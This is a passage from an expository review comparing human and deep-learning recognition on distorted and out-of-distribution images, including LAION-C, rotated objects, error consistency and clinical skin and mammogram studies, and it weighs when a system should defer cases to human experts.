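*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) was one of the first comparisons. Dodge and Karam expected any observer to do worse on degraded images, because degrading an image destroys information, and wanted to know whether people and networks lose similar amounts of accuracy. A later review, *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), reports that they used ten ImageNet categories, all kinds of dog, and that people outperformed the networks. A follow-up,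 *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), says the participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Telling dog breeds apart is closer to specialist work than telling a dog from a chair, but the researchers had little control over participants' screens or attention online.

The 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues were much more controlled, comparing 82,880 human answers on 12 kinds of distortion with the answers of three well-known networks. People and networks did about equally well when the colours were removed or inverted. People had a small lead at low contrast and a larger one with added noise, blur, rotation and several kinds of scrambling. As the images got worse, the networks also increasingly favoured certain categories. One network classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle, while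 people spread their guesses fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

A second experiment tested whether training on distorted images would close the gap. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each of several distortions. Each network then beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but the improvement did not transfer to other distortions. A network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, performed close to chance on images with uniform noise, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise scored 11% to 14% on the missing kind, while a network trained on that kind scored above 70%.

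These networks were an almost ideal case for handing unfamiliar images to people, because their accuracy collapsed on distortions they had not trained on, while people's accuracy fell much less. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a carnival, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise the things behind it. The result also suggested training the network on the distortion instead of handing the image to a person, because a network trained on confetti would outperform the person.

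Networks lost accuracy even when the change was too slight for most people to notice. In 2019 another group collected a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, using a procedure very similar to the original one. In theory the two sets should not differ, yet models did worse on the new one, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) recount in *LAION-C*, a more recent comparison of people and models. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested trained people on both sets and found that their accuracy held steady while the models' fell. People were therefore more robust to the change, but not necessarily more accurate than the models.

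### How models caught up

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was a larger comparison of 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers across 17 sets of images. Twelve sets used the distortions from 2018. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. This time several people saw the same images, so the researchers could compare people and models image by image.

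ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet, averaged 55.9% accuracy across the 17 sets. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, scored 73.3% after training on 14 million images, and Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, scored 82.9%. Both scores were higher than the human average, Noisy Student's by a wide margin.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. With 940 million training images, the same ResNet-50 design scored 67.7%, a gain of almost 12 points.

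Models were ahead on 12 of the 17 sets, and people were ahead on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict images and blurred photographs. Most of these remove an object's texture or make it misleading but preserve its outline, and people rely on outlines more than most networks do. Whether people were ahead therefore depended on what the distortion removed or changed, which an average over all 17 sets hides. That average would also have been different with a different choice of sets, and there is no natural list of distortions to choose from.

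The time limit biases the averages against people, who again had only 200 milliseconds per image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time. But the averages are also biased in people's favour, because they leave out every level of distortion at which people scored below 20%, even if a model still recognised some of the images. The researchers saw little point in analysing the errors of people who were guessing. The excluded images matter a great deal in a deferral system, because a detector would probably flag them and a person could do little with them.

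### Why blur and noise are no longer unfamiliar

Blurred and noisy photographs were new to a network trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly clean pictures. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blur, noise and compression artefacts are common.

Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. Models now do so well on ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness, that it barely separates good models from very good ones. Their scores may come from an ability to handle new corruptions or from training on similar images.

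The same doubt applies to the 2021 results. Geirhos and colleagues noted that the 400 million images with text used to train OpenAI's CLIP model probably included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures. They thought the training data was unlikely to include the cue conflict images or some of the stranger kinds of scrambling.

If a hospital's model reads blurry scans accurately, the hospital need not care which explanation is right. The explanation matters for distortions that nobody has foreseen, because training on blurred images may not help with those. A system also should not hand an image to an expert merely because it is blurred, since a model with broad training may have seen more blurred images than the expert has.

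### LAION-C

To compare people and web-trained models on truly new distortions, Li and colleagues designed six that almost never occur on the web. Their test, LAION-C, includes each distortion at five levels.

- Mosaic divides the photograph into tiles and replaces each with another small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways, separates its colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
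- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments that keep roughly the original colours.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C scored about 70 and ImageNet-C about 40 on a measure of how far each collection of images is from LAION. The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would have to guess. They applied the distortions to 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, producing more than 130,000 images.

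Nineteen university students gave 600 answers each, 11,400 in total. They could look at each image for 2.5 seconds, over ten times as long as in the earlier experiments, and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The researchers tested 58 vision models. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept images as well as text, on a sample of 48,000 images.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five levels. The column for the best vision model gives the highest published score on each distortion, so it combines several models. The column for the best person likewise combines the scores of different students. EVA-02 is a single large vision transformer.

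| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
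| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions. The best person beat it on Mosaic and, by half a point, on Glitched. Models led by the most when something covered the object or changed its brightness.

If a system used EVA-02, deferring every LAION-C image to an average participant would lower its accuracy from 66.8% to 47.0%. If it used a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the same policy would raise its accuracy from 19.9% to 47.0%. The argument for deferral therefore depends heavily on which model the system uses.

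People did better than every model at the strongest level of the Vertical Lines distortion. One large vision transformer scored 19.4% at that level, then 90.0% after the researchers trained it further on images with the LAION-C distortions. The lines therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and people used that information better than the original model did. But people's lead would disappear once developers could collect and train on examples of the new distortion.

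The models' large leads on covered objects need some caution, because Li and colleagues suspect that models recognised some objects from the visible background. Stickers hid about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it would be right on most photographs of boats but wrong about one in a car park, so its high score on Stickers would be weak evidence of how it handles a change of setting. People may use the background too, but Li and colleagues think that models use faint traces of it that people miss.

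The human scores are also less certain than one would expect from the number of answers. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one, and "the best person" means the best of about six. Testing more people would probably have raised the top human score, and the same is true of models. The value of a deferral system also depends on how well its own experts do, and their scores may be nearer the average than the best.

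### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested rotated objects rather than distorted pictures like those in LAION-C. It used computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated into positions people rarely see, with no background to provide clues. The 24 participants and the models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right half the time.

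With unlimited viewing time, participants were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, as often as on the upright ones. They took two seconds on average. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell to 88.4% with 150 milliseconds of viewing time and to 69.8% with 40 milliseconds. Accuracy on upright objects fell much less, to 90.2% at 40 milliseconds.

Five networks built only to classify images averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. The best, SWAG, scored 70.1% on rotated objects despite training on 3.6 billion images. Models that combine vision and language varied much more. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6%, close to the scores of people with unlimited time. GPT-4o scored 84.8%, SigLIP 84.0%, an earlier version of GPT-4 79.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, slightly below chance.

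Two-choice scores make weak performance look better than it is. If someone recognises a share r of the objects and guesses on the rest, the expected score is r + (1 − r)/2. A score of 69.8% therefore corresponds to recognising about 40% of the objects, and 98.9% to about 98%. So increasing the viewing time from 40 milliseconds to unlimited more than doubled the share of objects that people recognised.

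The next table gives people's accuracy minus the model's, in percentage points, for rotated objects.

| Viewing time for people | SWAG | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | −0.3 | −15.0 | −27.9 |
| 150 milliseconds | +18.3 | +3.6 | −9.3 |
| Unlimited | +28.8 | +14.1 | +1.2 |

If people had been given only 40 milliseconds to look, the results would have offered no reason to defer to them, but with no time limit there would have been a strong reason to do so for most models. The 2018 and 2021 comparisons are therefore doubtful evidence about experts, who can normally look for as long as a case needs. Ollikka and colleagues make the same point about the 2021 results. The extra time may let the brain gather more evidence, pass signals back and forth between its visual areas, or move the eyes to different parts of the object.

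More time does not always help, however. The students in the LAION-C experiment had 2.5 seconds, longer than people took on average with the rotated objects, and the best models still outperformed them. Looking longer helps when the picture contains enough to work out what the object is, as with a violin seen from one end, but it helps less when stickers cover nine tenths of the object. An expert who must clear a long queue of flagged images quickly may lose much of the advantage that unhurried people showed with the rotated objects.

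The choice of images put networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using a network called EfficientNet, which had failed on nearly half of the rotated images, and took the wrong answer in each pair from its guesses. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but other networks tend to fail on the same images. The five networks they compared averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others. Even on the easier poses, the best of the five scored 82% and people scored nearly 100%, so the selection explains only part of people's lead.

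Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people on this task, trailing by about one point, although the researchers could not tell whether its training data or its way of processing images was responsible. The models tested date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so a current model may have closed that small gap.

### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Average accuracy alone does not show whether deferral can help, because two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. Error consistency measures how much their errors fall on the same images. It compares how often both are right or both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated.

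If one observer is right with probability p and the other with probability q, the agreement expected by chance is

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If A is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The measure is 1 when the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each answer is right.

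Suppose a person and a model are each right on 75 of 100 images. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of them. If they agree in this way on 70 images, error consistency is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2. Both are right on 60 images and both are wrong on 10. On the other 30, the person alone is right on 15 and the model alone on 15. A system that always chose the correct answer on those 30 would get 90 of the 100 images right, compared with 75 for the person or the model alone.

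The table repeats the calculation for other values, with both observers still at 75%.

| Error consistency | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy with perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 22% | 14% | 86% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report error consistency between people and models of 0 to 0.4, though their chart caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. At these levels, a person and a model of equal accuracy would each get a fair number of images right that the other gets wrong. Deferring to people could help even when the model is more accurate overall. EVA-02 scored 66.8% on LAION-C, and the average person scored 47.0%. If their error consistency were 0.2, the person would be right and the model wrong on about 10% of images. Sending only those images to the person would raise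 accuracy by about 10 points, while sending every image would lower it by about 20.

No real system can identify exactly which images those are. In the example with two observers at 75%, a system that chose at random whenever they disagreed would stay at 75%. One that chose the right observer in 60% of the disagreements would reach 78%. A novelty signal improves on chance only if, among the images it flags, the person is right and the model wrong more often than the reverse. LAION-C images are all novel by design, so a system could not use novelty alone to choose which of them to hand over.

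People also disagree with one another about which images are hard. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts the error consistency between two people at about 0.39 on the 2021 images. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, CLIP's error consistency with people was 0.28. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, was at 0.17, so greater accuracy had not made its remaining errors more like human ones. A person consulted on Noisy Student's failures would be right more often than overall accuracy suggests, because people do not especially fail on the same images.

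*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 human answers according to how difficult people had found each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Except in the most extreme conditions, people's errors were more like other people's than like any model's. Convolutional networks, the older type of model, made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, but less human-like errors on very difficult ones. The models trained on both images and text, CLIP and BLIP, made human-like errors most consistently, though both are several years old.

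If people make similar errors, a second person is more likely than an equally accurate model to repeat the first person's mistake, which favours pairing a person with a model over pairing two people. But in 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing, according to the researchers' statistical test. Sending such images to a person would not help, however much people's errors differed from the model's.

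Researchers who study how closely models resemble people usually regard human-like errors as desirable. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that fails in human-like ways is more predictable and so easier to trust. But when a model hands cases to an expert, less human-like errors are better if accuracy is equal, because the expert can correct only errors that they would not have made themselves. Developers can partly influence how human-like a model's errors are. Chang Ortega and colleagues varied how much a network learned to label images and how much it learned what images generally look like, and found that a mixture of the two produced the most human-like errors. A developer who wants a model that works well with an expert might choose a different mixture, provided that it did not reduce accuracy.

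### Models trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training is another way to make a model robust. Developers train the model on images with tiny alterations designed to fool it, so that it learns to give the same answer with or without them. But in the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

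In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained models on 1,008 artificial images. They generated each image so that two of the models would confidently disagree about it, with one classifying it as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. On the images designed to make it disagree with another model, each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 85% of the time.

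The figures of about 50% show only that none of the four models was clearly more human-like than the others. Their average had to be 50%, because whenever two models gave opposite answers, a person who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that the researchers had not used to make the images. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

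These images have no correct answer beyond what people see in them, so the experiment measures agreement rather than accuracy. It is most relevant where human judgement is the standard, such as deciding whether most viewers would see a weapon in a picture. In those cases, people do better than models on unfamiliar images partly by definition. The experiment is less relevant to diagnosing a mole, because a biopsy can show that a dermatologist and a model are both wrong, even when dermatologists agree.

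### Students and everyday objects

Most participants in these experiments were students naming everyday objects. The 2018, LAION-C and unusual-pose experiments tested only students, while Reznik and colleagues recruited adults online. None of the studies tested professionals on the kind of image they interpret at work.

The students were identifying everyday objects, so their results could overstate or understate how well experts would do against models. Everyone has had far more practice recognising dogs and chairs than a radiologist has had with tumours. If people with that much practice lose to models on four or more of six new distortions, specialists may do no better on their own images. But specialists can zoom in, compare an earlier scan or ask for a better picture, which the students could not do.

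The task also excluded some of the hardest unfamiliar cases. The right answer was always among the choices offered and was always a category that people and most of the models already knew, so no participant had to recognise an object they had never heard of, as a doctor might have to with a condition they have never seen. The results therefore apply mainly to corrupted images and unusual viewpoints. For medical images, the experiment with filtered mammograms by Makino and colleagues is a closer test because its participants were radiologists.

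## Whether clinicians hold up better at new hospitals and on poor images

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of medical AI systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. AI did better than clinicians in studies that tested a system where it was developed, but slightly worse in studies that tested it in another city or country.

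| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians | Expert advantage | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where developers built the system | 82.9% | 77.3% | −5.6 points | below .001 |
| Another city or country | 74.1% | 76.3% | +2.2 points | .45 |

The expert advantage was 7.8 points higher at new hospitals, because AI scored 8.8 points lower there and clinicians only 1.0 point lower. Another review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers six models tested on both their original data and outside data. All six also did somewhat worse on the outside data, and specificity often fell the most. One, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms on older ones.

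### How much the review can show

A P value of .45 means that if clinicians and AI were equally accurate at new hospitals, chance would produce a gap of 2.2 points or more 45% of the time. It does not show that they are equally accurate. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' advantage of about −3.5 to +8 points. If handing cases to clinicians is worthwhile only when it gains more than 3 points, the interval includes values both above and below that threshold. Chen and colleagues call results like this one "parity", which is a stronger claim than their data support.

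The evidence that the expert advantage rises away from home is stronger than the evidence on whether that advantage is positive or negative. The two P values imply standard errors of about 2.9 points away from home and at most 1.7 points at home. If the two sets of studies are independent, the rise of 7.8 points is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences between the two sets of studies could also explain this result. Within each study, clinicians and AI diagnosed the same cases, so each row of the table is a reasonably fair comparison. But the rows cover different diseases, systems and doctors. If researchers tested older or weaker systems abroad, AI would score lower there even if moving a system didn't reduce its accuracy. The studies span more than two decades, and the type of system mattered. Deep learning systems scored 83.9% against 78.5%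 for clinicians, while simpler methods scored 78.9% against 76.8%, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

The review's definition of out-of-distribution is also coarse because it depends only on geography. It counts a hospital abroad as unfamiliar even if the scanner is the same and the patients are similar, but not a hospital across town with a different scanner. It also doesn't account for how familiar the cases were to the clinicians. If doctors were working at their own hospital, their steady accuracy would show only that they were used to their own patients.

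Chen and colleagues report that clinicians scored 82.2% in lower-middle-income countries and 77.5% in richer ones, and that AI scored 76.7%. These figures do not fit well with their warning that AI may match clinicians in poorer countries only because overworked doctors with worse equipment set a low standard. But only about eight studies came from lower-middle-income countries, so these averages are unreliable.

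The review's literature search ended in January 2024, so it covers mainly systems built for one task, such as finding cancer on a scan, and hardly any of the general-purpose models that have appeared since.

### The same algorithm online and in the clinic

Researchers can avoid the problem of unmatched studies by giving the same readers and algorithms images from both familiar and unfamiliar sources. An online study did this for pigmented skin lesions in August and September 2018, with people and algorithms diagnosing the same images. It involved 511 readers from 63 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, and 139 algorithms that 77 laboratories had entered in a contest. The laboratories had received 10,015 training images. Readers diagnosed images in batches of 30, choosing among seven types of lesion.

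The 27 experts with more than ten years of experience got 18.78 of 30 right on average, while the top three algorithms got 25.43. The experts trailed these algorithms by 11.4% on images from sources that had also supplied training images, and by 3.6% on images from new sources. HospiMedica's news report *AI Outperforms Humans in Diagnosis of Skin Lesions* gives 11.4% as the figure for new sources, but the study's abstract shows that the gap was smaller there.

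The experts were more robust to new sources than the algorithms but still less accurate. Their 3.6% deficit had a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 6.3%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Deferring every image from a new source to these experts would have lowered accuracy, but the size of the drop is unclear because the 11.4% and 3.6% figures appear to use a different scale from the batch scores. A gap of 6.65 answers in 30 is 22 points, which cannot be an average of 11.4 and 3.6.

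The contest's winning algorithm did much worse in real clinics. In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, Menzies, Sinz and colleagues tested it and a newer algorithm of their own at two specialist centres in Australia and Austria. Clinicians photographed 172 suspicious lesions with a phone and a simple optical attachment, and a pathologist examined the tissue to establish the correct diagnosis. Specialists diagnosed 125 lesions correctly, the contest winner 105, the newer algorithm 127 and doctors in training 90, according to a commentary by Matin and Dinnes (2023), *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*.

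The table gives the expert advantage, in percentage points, for each pairing of doctors and algorithm.

| Doctors | Contest winner | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +11.6 | −1.2 |
| Doctors in training | −8.7 | −21.5 |

A clinic that used the contest winner would have been more accurate overall if specialists had assessed every lesion instead, and less accurate if trainees had. Even specialists were not clearly more accurate overall than the newer algorithm.

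The move from online images to clinics cannot fully explain the contest winner's poor result, because other conditions changed too. Unlike the online readers, the specialists saw the patients in person. Clinicians had also already chosen every lesion for biopsy or removal, so the easy benign ones were missing. As Menzies and colleagues conclude, a lead in an experiment may not carry over to a clinic.

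Specialists and algorithms with similar totals can also make different mistakes. According to Matin and Dinnes, specialists recognised 34 of the 55 melanomas and the newer algorithm 28, but the algorithm recognised 64 of the 73 ordinary moles and the specialists 54. Missing a melanoma is usually much worse than mistaking a mole for something dangerous, so a hospital might prefer the specialists despite their slightly lower total.

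### Eight German hospitals

Tests at several new hospitals can show whether a result depends on one unusual clinic. In *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) tested an open-source algorithm, trained only on public image collections, at eight German university hospitals. Dermatologists there examined patients with suspected melanoma, recorded a diagnosis and took six close-up images of each lesion from different angles. The algorithm averaged its predictions across the six images.

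The researchers used one hospital's images to choose the score above which the algorithm would call a lesion melanoma. The test used 1,571 lesions from the other seven hospitals, including 653 melanomas. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas detected) and specificity (the share of other lesions correctly cleared).

| Hospital | Lesions | Dermatologists | Algorithm | Expert advantage |
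|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 567 | 78.3% | 77.2% | +1.1 points |
| 2 | 265 | 76.4% | 81.0% | −4.6 points |
| 3 | 66 | 75.8% | 61.5% | +14.3 points |
| 4 | 215 | 76.5% | 82.8% | −6.3 points |
| 5 | 106 | 80.0% | 85.2% | −5.2 points |
| 6 | 176 | 73.9% | 77.1% | −3.2 points |
| 7 | 176 | 80.6% | 82.2% | −1.6 points |
| All seven | 1,571 | 78.1% | 79.8% | −1.7 points |

The algorithm outperformed the dermatologists at five of the seven hospitals, even though the hospitals were new to the algorithm and familiar to the dermatologists who worked there. Those conditions should favor deferring to the dermatologists. However, Heinlein and colleagues counted any doctor treating skin disease in a dermatology department as a dermatologist, so not all of them were fully qualified specialists.

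Hospital 3 was the exception. Its patients were somewhat older, its lesions were larger, and about 11% of them had no pigment, compared with 2% elsewhere. Across all the hospitals, the algorithm's balanced accuracy on unpigmented lesions was 54.2%, against 84.1% for the dermatologists. It would therefore have made more sense to defer unpigmented lesions than to defer everything from an unfamiliar hospital. Hospital 3 also had only 27 lesions that were not melanoma. The algorithm cleared 9 of them and the dermatologists cleared 16, and that difference of seven lesions accounts for most of the 14-point gap.

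The algorithm performed well across different cameras. The test hospitals used three combinations of camera and dermatoscope, and the algorithm matched the dermatologists on one and outperformed them on the other two.

Whether the algorithm or the dermatologists did better overall depends on how one weighs the errors. The algorithm detected 602 melanomas and the dermatologists 479, but it also raised 142 more false alarms. The dermatologists had higher plain accuracy (78.9% of all lesions classified correctly, against 77.7%), but their balanced accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Both gaps are small. Heinlein and colleagues report extremely low P values, but these appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled versions of the same data, which can make almost any difference look significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the two balanced accuracies overlap.

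The dermatologists had a clearer lead on lesions where the algorithm was unsure. On the 240 lesions where its confidence was lowest, their balanced accuracy was 62.4%, while the algorithm's was 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Low confidence was a useful way to identify cases for the dermatologists here, whereas knowing which hospital a lesion came from mostly didn't help.

### Later evidence from clinics

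Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 studies that collected new patients' images in clinics instead of reusing old collections. Average balanced accuracy was 78.3% for AI and 77.4% for dermatologists. The two averages mostly come from different studies, because only three of the 11 included a direct comparison the reviewers could use. In those three, AI had higher specificity than dermatologists and similar or lower sensitivity, the opposite of the German result. Developers choose the score at which an algorithm reports cancer, so these differences may reflect that choice more than skill.

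In nine of the 11 studies, researchers selected patients whose lesions were pigmented, mole-like or already suspected of being melanoma, so the pooled result applies to a narrower range of cases than a dermatologist sees in a week. All the AI systems were convolutional networks, an older design. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a newer and much broader kind of model, but its reader study drew its images from the same 1,511 that the 2018 readers had seen.

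Dermatologists at a hospital trust in north-west England missed more skin cancers than an AI system in routine use there, but wrongly flagged far fewer non-cancerous lesions. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that the system assessed at the trust, beginning in November 2024. Among lesions that doctors later biopsied, the AI had a sensitivity of 95.3% for cancer and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. On 318 of these lesions, dermatologists named the exact diagnosis in 61.6% of cases, the AI in 28.6%, and the family doctors who had referred the patients in 22.5%.

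Part of the dermatologists' 33-point lead on exact diagnosis comes from the AI's design. Its designers wanted it to miss few cancers, so it may report a melanoma even when it considers a harmless mole more likely. The dermatologists could also examine the patient and see the AI's answer before giving their own. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that photographs from everyday practice were worse than those in the training data, which would also lower the AI's score. The service already routinely sent lesions to a dermatologist when the image was unsuitable for the AI to analyse, which happened in 208 cases, or about one lesion in six.

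### Seeing the patient or only the photograph

An earlier study in Seoul helps separate the benefit of examining the patient from any greater ability to interpret unfamiliar images. In *Assessment of deep neural networks*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) tested an algorithm trained on pictures from one hospital and from websites, without changing it, on 10,426 biopsied cases from another hospital. They compared its results with the diagnoses that 65 physicians had recorded after examining those patients. They also asked 44 dermatologists to diagnose a sample of the cases from photographs alone.

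| Comparison | Measure | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors examined the patient | Sensitivity | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Doctors examined the patient | Specificity | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Doctors saw only photographs | Sensitivity | 66.9% | 65.8% |
| Doctors saw only photographs | Specificity | 87.4% | 85.7% |

On the average of sensitivity and specificity, experts beat the AI by about 6.5 points when they could examine the patient and trailed it by 1.4 points when they could not. Most of the physicians' lead therefore probably came from the examination, and a dermatologist who received only the forwarded photograph would lose that lead.

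The two comparisons also used different doctors, and the sample for the photograph test left out 11 disorders that were very rare or absent from the algorithm's training. But those disorders made up only about 1% of all the cases, too few to explain a change of this size. The photographs were high-quality images from a hospital, so the test shows how well an algorithm performs at a new clinic, but not on poor images.

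### Poor photographs

Two years later, some of the same researchers tested a newer version of the algorithm on 1,282 photographs that people had taken of themselves, collected from a melanoma forum on Reddit (Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2022, *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*). They judged the quality of 787 images adequate and 495 inadequate. Six general physicians diagnosed all of the same images.

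| Measure | Image quality | Algorithm | Physicians | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | Adequate | 43.2% | 35.8% | −7.4 points |
| First diagnosis correct | Inadequate | 32.9% | 38.4% | +5.5 points |
| Correct diagnosis among first three | Adequate | 71.3% | 52.7% | −18.6 points |
| Correct diagnosis among first three | Inadequate | 60.8% | 53.3% | −7.5 points |

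If the system may give only one answer, the physicians did better than the algorithm on inadequate photographs, although they were not skin specialists, and worse on adequate ones. Handing them the cases with poor images would therefore have given them the group they handled better. But if the system may list three possibilities for someone else to check, the algorithm did better on both groups, and deferral would have lowered accuracy.

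The 5.5-point advantage is less certain than it looks. With 495 photographs, the algorithm's score alone is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The diagnoses used as correct answers also came from a vote among five specialists who looked at the pictures, because almost none of the people on Reddit could supply a biopsy result. Doctors who look at a blurry photograph may agree because they make the same guess, and they would then be scored as accurate even if the guess was wrong.

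The adequate and inadequate photographs also showed different people's lesions. The physicians did slightly better on the inadequate photographs, perhaps because the lesions in them were easier to recognise. If so, the scores probably understate how much poor image quality hurt both the physicians and the algorithm.

The algorithm reported cancer less readily on poor photographs. At the setting meant to catch most cancers, its sensitivity fell from 74.1% on adequate photographs to 52.6% on inadequate ones, while its specificity rose from 73.1% to 82.7%. Its ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones hardly changed, so a developer might recover some of the missed cancers without involving a doctor, by lowering the threshold for reporting cancer on poor photographs. Another option is to ask the patient for a better photograph, and the researchers had already built a tool to detect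 bad ones.

Han and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 340 teledermatology cases, again with photographs taken by patients. It was right in 46.5% of them, while dermatologists in an earlier study of the same cases were right in 60.1%. About a tenth of the patients had a disease the algorithm had not been trained to recognize. Leaving out those cases would raise its accuracy to about 52%, so the missing diseases probably account for less than half of the gap.

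### Blurring the same mammograms

Makino and colleagues support their argument about how doctors and networks see with an experiment on blurred mammograms. They took 720 screening exams, covering 1,440 breasts, 62 of which had cancer, and applied a filter that removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes. They used nine levels, from no filtering to severe.

Ten radiologists each read every exam at one randomly chosen level and said whether each breast had a malignant lesion. They saw each exam only once because remembering it could have influenced a second answer. Five copies of a neural network, trained from different starting points, read every exam at all nine levels.

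The radiologists' answers therefore had gaps, which the researchers filled with a statistical model. In this model, the probability that reader r calls breast n malignant at filter level s is

σ(b + μₙ + γₛ + νᵣ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term b is the general tendency to call that type of lesion malignant, μₙ is how suspicious the particular case looks, and νᵣ is the reader's own habit of calling many or few cancers. The remaining term, γₛ, is the effect of the filter, which the researchers estimated separately for each type of lesion. They also measured how well each group's answers still distinguished malignant from other cases as the filter got stronger.

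Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, and radiologists often have to zoom in to see them. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and less sharply localised. Filtering made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting malignant microcalcifications. For soft tissue lesions, it had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks markedly worse.

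Pooling the two types would have hidden this difference, and radiologists and networks would have seemed about equally robust.

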